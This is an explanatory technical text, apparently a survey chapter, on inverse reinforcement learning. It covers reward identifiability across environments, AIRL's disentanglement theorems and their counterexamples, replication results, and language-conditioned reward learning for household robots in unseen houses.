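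Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to separate the reward from the dynamics by making the reward depend only on the state. This rules out some rewards that would otherwise fit the same behaviour, but whether it is enough to separate the two depends on the environment. Suppose one action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and no other action leads to either. Rewards of 0 for both states then produce the same behaviour as rewards of 10 for A and −10 for B, because the action's expected reward is the same.

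### Watching the same person in several environments

Suppose the robot can watch the person choose at odds of 0.5 and 0.5 and also at 0.6 and 0.4. If β is known and the safe action pays 1, the person's choices reveal the value of the gamble each time. Call the values v₁ and v₂, and the rewards for A and B x and y:

0.5x + 0.5y = v₁
0.6x + 0.4y = v₂

The solution is x = 5v₂ − 4v₁ and y = 6v₁ − 5v₂. If v₁ and v₂ are both 0, the person is indifferent between A and B. If v₁ is 0 and v₂ is 2, then x is 10 and y is −10. A gamble with three outcomes would need a third set of odds.

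*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) was an early proposal to infer rewards from behaviour in several environments. It separates ambiguity that comes from equivalent ways of writing a reward, which it describes as superficial, from ambiguity that better experiments could remove. A learner that can observe behaviour in any environment it chooses can identify a reward on d states to within ε using on the order of log(d/ε) environments. For a learner with a restricted choice, the paper gives a greedy algorithm that picks environments to shrink the set of possible rewards.

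Later work asks when two given environments are enough. Let the reward depend only on state and action. A change to the reward escapes notice in environment 1 if it equals γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) for some Φ₁, and in environment 2 if it equals the same expression with a 2 in place of each 1. So a change escapes notice in both if

γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s), for every s and a

Constant functions can always solve these equations, and they add the same number to every reward. If there are no other solutions, the two policies determine the reward up to that number. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) calls such environments value-distinguishing and finds that two are typically enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this as a condition on a matrix's rank. With |S| states, the equations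 have 2|S| unknowns, the values of Φ₁ and Φ₂, so the matrix must have rank 2|S| − 1 to leave only the constant solutions. The paper also considers two experts with the same dynamics but different discount factors, such as a patient person and a hurried one in the same flat.

The remaining constant does no harm if the robot keeps receiving it after the delivery. But if the run ends at delivery, an extra +1 per step makes pacing forever worth 20 and delivery by the edge route only about 15.

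The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of both policies. In the gamble, an error of 0.1 in v₂ shifts the estimate of x by 0.5. If the second environment had odds of 0.51 and 0.49, the same error would shift the estimate by 5, although the equations would still have exactly one solution. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) addresses the corresponding problem for shaping. It replaces the pass-or-fail rank test with principal angles, which measure how close two linear spaces come to overlapping. Here, each space is the set of reward changes that cannot be detected in one of the environments. Two nearly identical flats would pass the rank test but still be of little use to a robot that has seen only a few demonstrations.

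A different layout can help identify the reward even if the dynamics stay deterministic. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights undetermined, because it can only compare trajectories that are possible in that environment. In the first flat, for example, no comparison of routes can separate a weight on "rug" from a weight on "blue", but comparing routes in a flat with a blue bath mat can.

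Their algorithm first picks environments that add new constraints on the weights, then picks demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops within them. They generated 50 layouts in each of two simulated grid domains and kept 10 for testing. Rewards taught this way led to no loss on the test layouts in the first domain and close to zero loss in the second, where the agent has to avoid lava. Spreading the same number of queries evenly over the environments did worse in both domains. With demonstrations as feedback, the algorithm needed an average of only 4.3 environments in the first domain and 5.5 in the second.

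These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated teacher knows the true weights and the dynamics of every training environment, the test layouts come from the same generator as the training layouts, and every move succeeds. The experiments therefore support transfer to new layouts but don't test the slippery floor. *MAVRL* (2026) changes the dynamics after learning, such as by making moves in a grid less reliable or altering gravity and wind in a simulated moon landing. Policies trained on rewards from several types of feedback were generally more robust to these changes than policies trained on rewards from a single type or by imitation.

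### What an instruction adds

Different types of feedback can help even in one environment if they leave different things undetermined. For example, the person could watch two short clips, one in which the gamble ends in A and one in which nothing happens, and say which is better. If the rewards are 10 and −10, a noisily rational person picks A almost every time, but if both are 0, they pick it only half the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited such comparisons, between fragments of any length, determine the reward of every transition that can happen. Recovering the exact numbers requires knowing the form of the noise in the person's choices, but a few answers would be enough to distinguish these two pairs of rewards.

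An instruction can resemble either a demonstration or one of these comparisons. Skalse and colleagues do not analyse instructions, but a short derivation extends their results. Suppose the speaker chooses words according to how well the robot will do on hearing them:

P(u | R) ∝ exp(β J_R(π_u))

Here u is an instruction, π_u is the policy that the robot follows on hearing it, and J_R(π_u) is the expected return of that policy in the first environment. Successor redistribution leaves every J the same. Shaping subtracts the average of Φ over starting states from every J, and this constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The instruction is therefore equally likely under both rewards, so hearing it doesn't change the robot's beliefs about them. This is an instance of a general principle in Skalse and colleagues' paper, that anything that can be computed from an ambiguous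 quantity is at least as ambiguous.

In the gamble, a speaker of this kind with a β of 1 can say "take the safe one" or "take the gamble". The speaker says the first with probability 0.73 whether A and B are worth 0 and 0 or 10 and −10. If the speaker expected the robot to face odds of 0.6 and 0.4, that probability would still be 0.73 for the first pair of rewards but 0.27 for the second, so the words would carry information that behaviour in training does not. What an instruction reveals therefore depends on which environment the speaker has in mind, and someone who wants a mug moved is probably thinking of the flat they are in.

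An instruction can also help by naming the outcome. Suppose the speaker says "don't end up in B", and that people say this with probability 0.9 if B has a negative reward and 0.05 otherwise. If the robot began with a probability of 0.01 on (10, −10) and 0.99 on (0, 0), the instruction raises the probability of (10, −10) to 0.15. This likelihood depends on the reward for B rather than on an average over A and B, so redistributing reward between them can change it. The robot benefits only if it models the words this way, and it loses the information if it scores a sentence only by the return of the behaviour that would follow.

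Unlike comparisons between possible trajectories, words can also refer to things that never happen in the first environment. "Keep off the rug" applies whether the robot drives or slides onto it. If the robot takes the phrase to be about where it ends up, the reward for a slide must be negative, which rules out the +10.

The evidence leaves open how negative the weight on the rug should be. With a weight of either −1 or −100, the robot goes round the edge on a dry floor. On the wet floor, each step along the edge has a 10% chance of a slide onto the rug. A weight of −1 then subtracts an average of 0.1 per step, and the robot still delivers the mug. A weight of −100 subtracts an average of 10 per step, as much as the delivery is worth, and the robot stays in the study.

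## Learning rewards that are independent of the dynamics

If the reward depends only on the current state, a learner cannot give +10 for sliding onto the rug and −1 for driving onto it, because both end with the robot on the rug. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces AIRL, a method built around state-only rewards. AIRL aims for a disentangled reward, which is one that has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set.

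### A contest between a policy and a discriminator

AIRL borrows its design from generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. Here the samples are the robot's steps and the real data are an expert's. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The robot follows its current policy π and records its steps.
2. The discriminator learns to estimate D, the probability that a given step came from the expert.
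3. Each of the robot's steps receives a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which is high if the step looks like the expert's.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on that reward.

An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy against a discriminator in the same way, but to copy behaviour. When it succeeds, the robot's steps are indistinguishable from the expert's, so the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere. The final discriminator is therefore useless as a reward for training another policy.

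AIRL avoids this by fixing the discriminator's form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

The learner adjusts only f, because the robot's policy already gives π(a | s), the probability that it takes action a in state s. With this form, the reward in step 3 is f − log π, so the policy maximises f plus a bonus for randomness. When D reaches 0.5, exp f equals π, which by then matches the expert's policy, so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. If the expert takes the left door 90% of the time, f is −0.11 for the left door and −2.30 for the right.

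In the maximum causal entropy model, that logarithm is also the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s. Fu and colleagues point out that the advantage is a valid reward in the training environment but a "heavily entangled" one, because it scores each action by what the best policy does in that environment.

### Two doors that swap places

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads through a passage to the kitchen, where the robot gets a reward of 1, and the right door leads through a passage to the bathroom, where it gets no reward. The run ends in either room. With a γ of 0.9, going left has a value of 0.9², or 0.81, because the reward is two steps away, and going right has a value of 0. For an expert who never makes mistakes, the advantage is 0 for the left door and −0.81 for the right. The robot has no other choices, so every other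 step has an advantage of 0.

Now a builder swaps where the doors lead. Under the advantage reward, going left still earns 0 in total and going right still earns −0.81, so the robot goes left and ends up in the bathroom. The learned reward ranks the doors correctly for the old flat, but it doesn't depend on whether the robot reaches the kitchen.

Fu and colleagues split f into a reward term g and a shaping term h:

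f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

When moves are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage has exactly this form, r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). The split therefore fits if g is the true reward and h is the value of each state:

| Place | g | h |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen passage | 0 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Bathroom passage | 0 | 0 |
| Bathroom | 0 | 0 |

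For the left door, f is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81, which is 0. For the right door, it is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.81, which is −0.81. A function of the current state alone would give both doors the same value, so the difference comes from h. After training, the engineer discards h and re-optimises the robot's behaviour for g in the altered flat. The only reward left is in the kitchen, so the robot goes right.

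### When g is the true reward

This split between g and h is not guaranteed. In the same flat, g could instead give 0.9 in the kitchen passage and 0 in the kitchen, with h equal to 0 in the kitchen and unchanged elsewhere. Every value of f stays the same, so the discriminator does equally well. This g still works when the doors are swapped. But if the builder leaves the doors alone and swaps the rooms at the ends of the passages, a robot following this g goes down the old kitchen passage and into the bathroom.

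Theorem 5.1 in Fu and colleagues' paper states when the problem goes away. Suppose the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned reward produces the optimal policy in training. If the training dynamics satisfy a decomposability condition, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant and is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. (The constant is harmless only if it can't change how long a run lasts, as the robot that paced forever to avoid ending its run showed.)

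The dynamics satisfy the condition if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step. Links also chain, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. In the two-door flat, only the two passages are linked, because both open off the hall.

The proof starts from the fact that if two state-only rewards produce the same behaviour, their difference has the form

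b(s) = γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s), for every action a

where φ is some function of the state and E averages over the next states that a leads to. Since b doesn't depend on the action, the average of φ must be the same for every action available in s. If moves are deterministic, φ must therefore be equal at all the places that the robot can reach from s in one step. Links carry this equality across the whole environment, so φ is constant, and so is b.

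A chessboard shows what happens without enough links. Suppose a robot moves one square up, down, left or right at every step, always has to move, and never tries to leave the board. Each move takes it from one colour to the other, so no square leads to both a black and a white square. Let φ be −1 on black squares and 1 on white ones. With a γ of 0.9, this adds 1.9 to the reward on every black square and −1.9 on every white one. Any endless run that starts on black gains

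1.9 − 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.9² × 1.9 − … = 1

in total, whatever route it takes, and any that starts on white loses 1. The addition therefore has no effect on behaviour, and no amount of training data can reveal it.

Then an engineer lets the robot stand still. Suppose the kitchen is a white square with a true reward of 1 per step, and every other square has a true reward of 0. Staying in the kitchen is worth 10 under the true reward. Under the learned reward, it is worth −9, while staying on a black square is worth 1.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 19, so the robot goes to the nearest black square and stays there.

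If the robot could stand still during training, every square would be linked to its neighbours and the ambiguity would disappear. A single wall that kept the robot on its current square would also remove the ambiguity, because one link between a black and a white square connects the two colours. Most household robots can stop, so this particular failure is easy to avoid.

### A gap when the dynamics are random

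The step from equal averages to equal values of φ fails if an action can lead to several states. Theorem 5.1 does not assume deterministic dynamics, but a small example shows that it needs either that assumption or a stronger condition on the dynamics than the one it states.

Suppose a building has three rooms, X, A and B. From any of them, a robot can walk to X or take a faulty lift, which goes to A or B with equal probability. The robot can reach all three rooms from each room, so all the rooms are linked and the decomposability condition holds. But let φ be 0 in X, −10 in A and 10 in B. The average of φ over the next room is 0 for both actions, so adding 10 to the reward in A and −10 to the reward in B doesn't change which action is best until the lift's odds change, as with the earlier zero-average gamble.

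The theorem requires that only a constant φ has the same average for all actions in each state. The links guarantee this when moves are deterministic. When moves are random, an engineer who knows the dynamics can test this by writing one equation for each state and pair of actions and seeing whether only constants solve them all. Fu and colleagues assume deterministic moves in a separate proof that g recovers the true reward and h the value function, up to constants.

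### Whether a disentangled reward has to depend on the state alone

Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This can't be right as stated, since potential shaping adds a term that depends on the next state but preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics.

In the two-door flat, suppose the engineer keeps all of f, including h, as a function of the state, the action and the next state. After the swap, the left door leads to the bathroom passage, where h is 0, so f is −0.81. The right door leads to the kitchen passage, so f is 0. The robot therefore takes the right door, even though this reward is not state-only.

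The counterexample in Fu and colleagues' proof is a reward that depends only on the state and action. Shaping written this way has the old dynamics built in, as in the slippery rug example, so it fails when two actions swap their effects.

When the true reward is state-only, the theorem's conclusion holds for learned rewards that depend on the state and action. Under dynamics where all actions in a state have the same effect, those actions are equally good under the true reward, so a learned reward that differs between them produces the wrong policy.

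A state-only reward is thus a safe choice, but not the only one. It prevents successor redistribution, which a reward on next states would allow. But it cannot represent an objective such as "don't waste energy" or "don't slam the door" unless the state records the energy used or the slam. Both parts of the mug instruction concern states, so neither needs an action term.

"All dynamics" in these theorems also covers only changes in what actions do, with the set of states held fixed. This includes a moved wall, because the robot's possible positions stay the same, but not a blue bath mat, because a state with a mat in it did not exist in training. A reward that lists a number for each square of the old floor has no number for the mat.

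### Random problems, a shifted wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random problems with 16 states, 4 actions and a true reward of 1 in a single state. They then replaced the transition probabilities with new random ones and retrained a policy on the learned reward. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the retrained policy was optimal. With a g that could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage, and the retrained policy did only slightly better than random actions.

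The corrected condition would predict this success. Four actions in each of 16 states give 48 independent comparisons between actions, for 16 unknown values of φ. When the probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous range, almost certainly only a constant φ satisfies all of these equations. Random problems are therefore an easy test of whether the reward can be identified, and buildings with corridors and doors have much more structure.

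In the second experiment, a point moved through a two-dimensional maze to a goal. During training it had to go around the left side of a wall, and at test time around the right side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old path, which was now blocked. A policy learned with GAIL and transferred directly to the new maze scored −29.9.

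The third experiment changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and at test time Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its front legs. They averaged the scores over five runs. GAN-GCL, one of the comparison methods, uses a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| A new policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
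| A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| A new policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| A new policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| The old policy, copied with GAIL | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about moving forwards, not just the original gait. But the ant's score of 130.3 was only 41% of what it could achieve with the true reward. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from errors in the learned reward and how much from the difficulty of training on it.

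Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a neural network for h, which probably helped the reward transfer. A linear reward can favor faster forward movement if speed is part of the state, but it has little capacity to store details of a gait. The theorems don't address linear rewards, so some of the transfer may be due to this choice rather than to the split between g and h.

Restricting the reward to states also lowered scores before any transfer. On a standard running task with a simulated cheetah, ordinary AIRL scored 1,839.8, the state-only version 891.9, and the expert 1,811.2. The difference was smaller on the normal ant task, where ordinary AIRL scored 1,238.6 and the state-only version 1,089.3.

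Fu and colleagues generated all the demonstrations with an expert policy trained on the true reward, which they hid from the learner. Such an expert fits the method's assumptions much better than a person would, and it can supply as many demonstrations as the experiment needs. None of the tasks included an instruction, so the results concern only learning a transferable reward from behaviour.

### Attempts to repeat the result

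Other researchers have found AIRL hard to reproduce. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) reimplemented it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience, instead of Fu and colleagues' original algorithm. They report that it performed poorly "even after tremendous tuning". With 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories, it reached 0.00 of the expert's return in the normal ant task and 0.19 in the cheetah task. A new policy trained on its cheetah reward scored −0.03 of the expert's return. These failures happened in the training environment, so they show that AIRL's training can fail, not that a well-trained AIRL reward fails to transfer.

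For the disabled ant, the same paper reports scores of 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward. Fu and colleagues published the same numbers to the decimal, so these are almost certainly copies. The paper's score for the transferred GAIL policy, −29.9, matches Fu and colleagues' score for the maze, not their −58.8 for the ant. The table therefore adds no independent evidence about AIRL.

Ni and colleagues also criticise AIRL's mathematical justification. Fu and colleagues argue that training the discriminator amounts to fitting the maximum-entropy model, but this requires weights that correct for differences between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. According to *f-IRL*, AIRL's weights are correct only once the policy matches the expert and the discriminator is optimal. Before then, training may push the reward in a biased direction.

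An alternative method compares how often the expert and the robot visit each state. It trains a policy on the current reward, raises the reward for trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the robot does, and repeats. In four simulated locomotion tasks, new policies trained from scratch on the resulting rewards earned 0.82 to 1.02 times the expert's return. On the disabled ant, the method scored 141.1 and an older maximum-entropy method with a state-only reward scored 145.5, so adversarial training does not seem necessary for this kind of transfer. Both scores are less than half the score with the true reward.

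*oIRL* (2020) reports AIRL's scores on two other altered ants. On an ant with legs twice as long, AIRL scored −11.6, compared with 142.9 for training on the true reward. On an ant with one leg shortened, it scored 134.3, compared with 335.4. However, the experiment moved the trained policy into the new body without re-optimising anything, so the low scores show that AIRL's policies transfer badly, but not whether its rewards do too. The paper's own method, which learns a separate reward and policy for each of several subtasks, scored at best 4.7 and 167.1 in the same kind of test.

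The maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues is more damaging, because the adversarial method it used, AIRL, produced a good policy but a reward on which new policies failed even in the original maze. A remark in Fu and colleagues' appendix suggests how this can happen. The discriminator only has to separate the expert's steps from those of the current policy, so the final reward may no longer penalise mistakes that earlier policies learned to avoid. A new policy starts out making those mistakes. Fu and colleagues kept steps from the previous 20 rounds of training as negative examples, which they say mitigates the problem somewhat.

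### Whether the training algorithm is to blame

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL against reports of poor transfer. They argue that large environments nearly always satisfy its condition on the dynamics, so the poor transfer must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm AIRL uses.

Their proof begins with the difference b(s) between the learned and true rewards, which must satisfy b(s) = γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s) for every action. They then average over the actions of the optimal policy, which leaves one equation per state:

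b(s) = γ Σ P̄(s′ | s) φ(s′) − φ(s)

P̄(s′ | s) is the probability of going from s to s′ when the expert chooses the action. They conclude that, for γ close to 1, φ has to be constant if the matrix P̄ − I has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

The averaging removes the requirement that the expected φ be equal for every action in a state, which had ruled out most choices of φ. Any φ is now allowed, because b can be defined as the value of the right-hand side for that φ. The rank condition shows that φ is constant if b is zero, but the proof was supposed to establish that b is zero, or at least constant.

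The chessboard example shows that the rank condition can hold in an environment where the learned reward does not transfer. A noisily rational person makes every legal move some of the time and can get from any square to any other, which is enough to give P̄ − I a rank of |S| − 1, but the extra 1.9 on black squares remains undetectable.

The second part of the argument uses random matrix theory. Zhang and colleagues treat the unknown transition probabilities as random and show that, as the number of states grows, exactly one singular value of P̄ − I is 0 and the others approach 1. A singular value near 0 would mean that the matrix is close to losing rank. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result, which still holds when some transitions are blocked to represent obstacles.

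But in this model a single step can take the robot from almost any state to almost any other, which isn't true on a real floor. For a ring of 100 rooms in which the robot steps either way with equal probability, the smallest singular value above 0 is about 0.002. So even the condition they chose is much less secure in a building than the theory suggests.

Their explanation for the failures doesn't depend on this proof. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from steps taken by the current policy, whereas SAC also learns from steps taken by earlier policies. Zhang and colleagues argue that correcting for the difference between the policies makes the updates noisier, because each update is multiplied by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, and that AIRL needs stable updates to recover the reward. They therefore recommend PPO for learning the reward and SAC for re-optimising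 it in the new environment, where using data efficiently matters more.

They tested this on five transfers: three between mazes with different walls, and two from the normal ant to ants with disabled or double-length legs. Over five random seeds, learning the reward with PPO and then training on it with SAC did nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five transfers. Learning the reward with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm they used afterwards, which is consistent with Ni and colleagues' failure with SAC. These results are the best evidence so far that AIRL rewards can transfer when the training works.

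The reason may still differ from the one they give. SAC does not normally use the probability ratio in their calculation, so that ratio can't be the source of the extra noise. Steps from old policies could instead disrupt training against the discriminator, whose formula assumes that the steps come from the current policy.

It is also not entirely clear which reward the experiments transferred. The algorithm as printed passes log D − log(1 − D) to the new environment, not g. This equals f − log π, which includes the shaping term and the old policy, and it is 0 for every step in the original environment when training succeeds. The experiments presumably used g, since a reward of 0 on familiar steps could hardly have produced such good results.

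The ant and the point in the maze can both stay roughly where they are, and Fu and colleagues state that all their environments satisfy the decomposability condition. Zhang and colleagues are therefore probably right that ambiguity about the reward was not the main problem in these benchmarks, although their proof doesn't show it. In a new building, an engineer would need to check both the dynamics and the training. One easy way to check the training is to train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward in the original building first.

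### Demonstrators with different habits

AIRL pools all expert steps, which can cause errors even if training is stable. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) considers experts who do the same task but have different personal preferences. Suppose two people show a robot how to carry the mug to the kitchen, and the one who gives most of the demonstrations always walks past the window to look out. Being near the window then helps the discriminator recognise expert steps, so the learned reward favours it. If somebody later moves the kitchen door, the robot may make an unnecessary detour to the window.

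The proposed remedy is to keep each person's demonstrations separate and add a penalty during training. The penalty favours features for which the probability that a step is expert-level, given those features, is the same for every person. Progress towards the kitchen meets this condition, but nearness to the window does not, because it indicates an expert step for only one of the two people.

This differs from worst-case training, in which the learner optimizes for whichever group it currently fits least. Ovinnikov and colleagues warn that such a learner can overfit to that group's habits. They report that policies trained on their invariant rewards performed better after the dynamics changed, in small, exactly solvable problems and in large continuous ones.

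Their analysis also complicates the case for state-only rewards. A demonstrator's choice of action affects which state comes next. If the reward leaves out the action, the next state can carry information about who gave the demonstration, and the learner may mistake something specific to that person for a sign of good performance. Removing actions protects the reward from one kind of entanglement with the dynamics but can introduce this error when the demonstrators differ.

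The method can remove a misleading feature only if that feature predicts expert steps better in some groups than in others. If everybody who demonstrates the mug task avoids the rug, and the rug is the only blue thing on the floor, "on something blue" predicts expert steps equally well in every group, so the penalty doesn't remove it. The penalty could also remove a feature that matters. If only one of the two people cares about the rug, the learner will treat avoiding it as a personal habit, even if that person gives the robot its next instruction.

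## Turning instructions into reward functions for unseen houses

AIRL learns a reward for one task at a time, so every new instruction would need new demonstrations. A household robot has to turn an unfamiliar instruction into a reward, often in a house where nobody has demonstrated any tasks. Researchers have tried to do this with hand-built symbols, networks trained in simulated houses and, more recently, large models trained on robot videos.

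### Rewards made of named objects and rooms

MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, built a system that translates an instruction into a symbolic reward. Earlier systems translated instructions into sequences of robot actions, which often worked in only one situation. A symbolic reward names objects and places instead. For the mug instruction, it could include

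objectInRoom(mug, kitchen)

which is true when the mug is in the kitchen. A planner then finds the route.

The system learns what words mean from instructions paired with demonstrations. *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014) describes the underlying model, which treats the words and the demonstrated behaviour as results of the same task. A demonstration that ends with a block in the red room is therefore evidence about what "red" and "room" mean. To link words to symbols, the system uses IBM Model 2, a statistical method for translating between human languages. It scores each candidate reward by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier calculation for "keep off the rug".

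*Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) explains how such a reward can transfer. Suppose the blue room is always room 1 on the robot's map during training. If the system translates "the blue room" as "room 1", it will fail in a building where room 1 is green. MacGlashan and colleagues use a "lifted" reward, which leaves the room unspecified but requires it to be blue. In each new building, a separate grounding step finds a blue room and puts it into the reward.

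MacGlashan and colleagues report that their model generalised to new environments and to a robot with a different set of actions. The model can transfer to a different robot because the reward doesn't depend on actions, so each robot can plan its own way to the kitchen.

A lifted reward also helps in the building with no kitchen, because the grounding step finds nothing to fill the blank and the robot could report the problem before it moves. With the weighted reward, it would just stay in the study. A second mug is harder to handle. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017) uses a lookup table from descriptions to rooms as its grounding step, and notes that objects with overlapping attributes would need something more advanced.

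The main drawback is that a designer has to decide in advance which rewards are possible. "Keep off the rug" needs a symbol for touching the rug and a rule for combining it with the delivery. If the designer leaves these out, no instruction, however clear, can make the robot avoid the rug.

### A network that takes in the instruction and the view

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu and colleagues replaced the hand-built symbols with a neural network. Their method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), takes an instruction and what the robot sees, and returns a numerical reward.

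The robot sees four small images, one for each compass direction. The network turns the instruction and each image into a list of 32 numbers, then adds the four image lists together. It multiplies the sum by the instruction list, element by element, and a final layer converts the result into a reward. The multiplication lets the instruction determine which visual features affect the reward. For "go to the cup", it could keep a feature that responds to cups and suppress one that responds to beds.

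For each feature, the network keeps only the strongest response in an image, wherever it occurs. When Fu and colleagues instead used a layer that treats each position separately, success on new tasks fell from 49.7% to 38.4%. Ignoring position probably helps transfer because a cup can appear anywhere in the view.

Training uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with one reward network for all the tasks. Each update goes as follows:

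1. Pick a training task, with its instruction and demonstrations.
2. Use the map of the house to compute the best policy for the current reward exactly.
3. Compare how often the demonstrations and this policy visit each state and take each action.
4. Raise the reward where the demonstrations go more often, and lower it where the policy goes more often.

In symbols, the update to the network's parameters θ is proportional to

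Σ (ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)) ∇r_θ(o(s), a, L)

where the sum runs over states and actions, ρ_D and ρ_θ are the visit frequencies for the demonstrations and the policy, o(s) is the view from state s, and L is the instruction. For example, if the demonstrations spend 20% of their steps beside the bed and the policy spends 5%, the update raises the reward for the view from there with a weight of 0.15.

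Step 2 is exact because each house is a small grid with known dynamics. Fu and colleagues chose this setup to separate language learning from the difficulties of reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The method needs the map only for training, since computing a reward in a new house requires just the images and the instruction.

### Why the reward can't use map coordinates

The formula uses o(s) instead of s because every house has its own set of states. The square at column 4, row 7 might be in the kitchen of one house, in the bathroom of another and outside the walls of a third. A reward for that square could be correct in the first house but would be meaningless in the others. However, a view that contains a cooker and a sink is evidence of a kitchen in any house, so the same network can score views from all the houses.

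A reward defined on observations assigns values even to states that did not exist in training, which a reward that lists a number for each square cannot do, but those values may be wrong.

The drawback is that the network can't distinguish states that look the same. Suppose it has learned to reward the robot for views with a mug and kitchen furniture. If there is already another mug by the sink, the robot earns the reward as soon as it enters the kitchen, whether or not it has brought the speaker's mug. The learned reward then matches the "any mug" reading, even though no one chose that reading.

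The images in these experiments were also easier to interpret than a camera's. The simulator labelled every pixel with one of 61 classes, such as "bed" or "cup", and the network received only these labels. Because the input contained no colours, the network could not confuse "rug" with "blue", but it also could not have followed an instruction about "the blue mug".

### Success rates in 76 houses

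Fu and colleagues created 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts with 14 objects. In 697 of the tasks, the robot had to go to an object or room, and in the other 716, it had to move an object. A fixed grammar produced instructions of the form "go to X" or "move X to Y".

The training set had 1,004 tasks, each with 10 demonstrations from an optimal policy. Another 236 test tasks used new combinations of objects and places in the training houses, and 173 took place in houses not used in training. Those houses contained familiar kinds of objects, so the tests cover new layouts but not new kinds of objects. They also don't cover freely worded instructions.

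The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL-Exact | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Regression on the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

Policy cloning trains a network to copy the optimal actions directly. GAIL-Exact uses the GAIL discriminator as the reward but computes policies exactly, as LC-RL does. Regression trains the reward network on the true rewards, which a household robot would not have, so it serves as an upper bound.

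In new houses, LC-RL completes about four times as many tasks as cloning. Part of this advantage comes from the planner. GAIL-Exact, LC-RL and regression are scored using an exact plan computed from a map of the new house, while the cloned policy acts on its images alone. GAIL-Exact, whose reward is less suited to transfer, still beats cloning by almost 20 points. Cloning also did badly in the training houses, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain its low score in new ones.

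LC-RL and GAIL-Exact tie in training, but LC-RL is ahead by 8.1 points in new houses. Fu and colleagues expected this, because the two methods are equivalent in training but the GAIL discriminator doesn't correspond to the true reward. The evidence is modest, because 8.1 points is about 14 of the 173 tasks and the table gives no margin of error. In the old houses, the gap on new tasks is only 2.1 points, and GAIL-Exact is ahead on the "go to" tasks, 50.4% to 47.8%.

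The gap between LC-RL and regression is much larger, at 29.3 points in new houses. Both methods used the same images and instructions, so most of this gap probably comes from learning from demonstrations instead of true rewards. Even regression, which was trained on the true reward for every training state, completed only 65.7% of the tasks in new houses, down from 86.1% in training. A reward function learned from true rewards can therefore still be wrong in an unfamiliar house.

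### Arriving with the object still in hand

Besides misidentifying objects and places, LC-RL often rewarded the robot for reaching the destination even if it hadn't put the object down. With the mug instruction, the robot could earn the reward by standing in the kitchen with the mug still in its gripper.

One likely cause is that in each demonstration the robot reaches the destination just before it puts the object down, so the two events almost always occur together. The images seem to contain enough information to distinguish the two, since regression completed 87.0% of the "move" tasks in training and LC-RL completed 63.8%.

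Fu and colleagues write that this error makes scores on the "move" tasks much lower than on the "go to" tasks. Their table only partly supports this. LC-RL scores 5.9 points lower on "move" tasks than on "go to" tasks in training and 7.3 points lower in new houses, but 8.9 points higher on new tasks in the old houses. The error may be common but not explain most of the failures.

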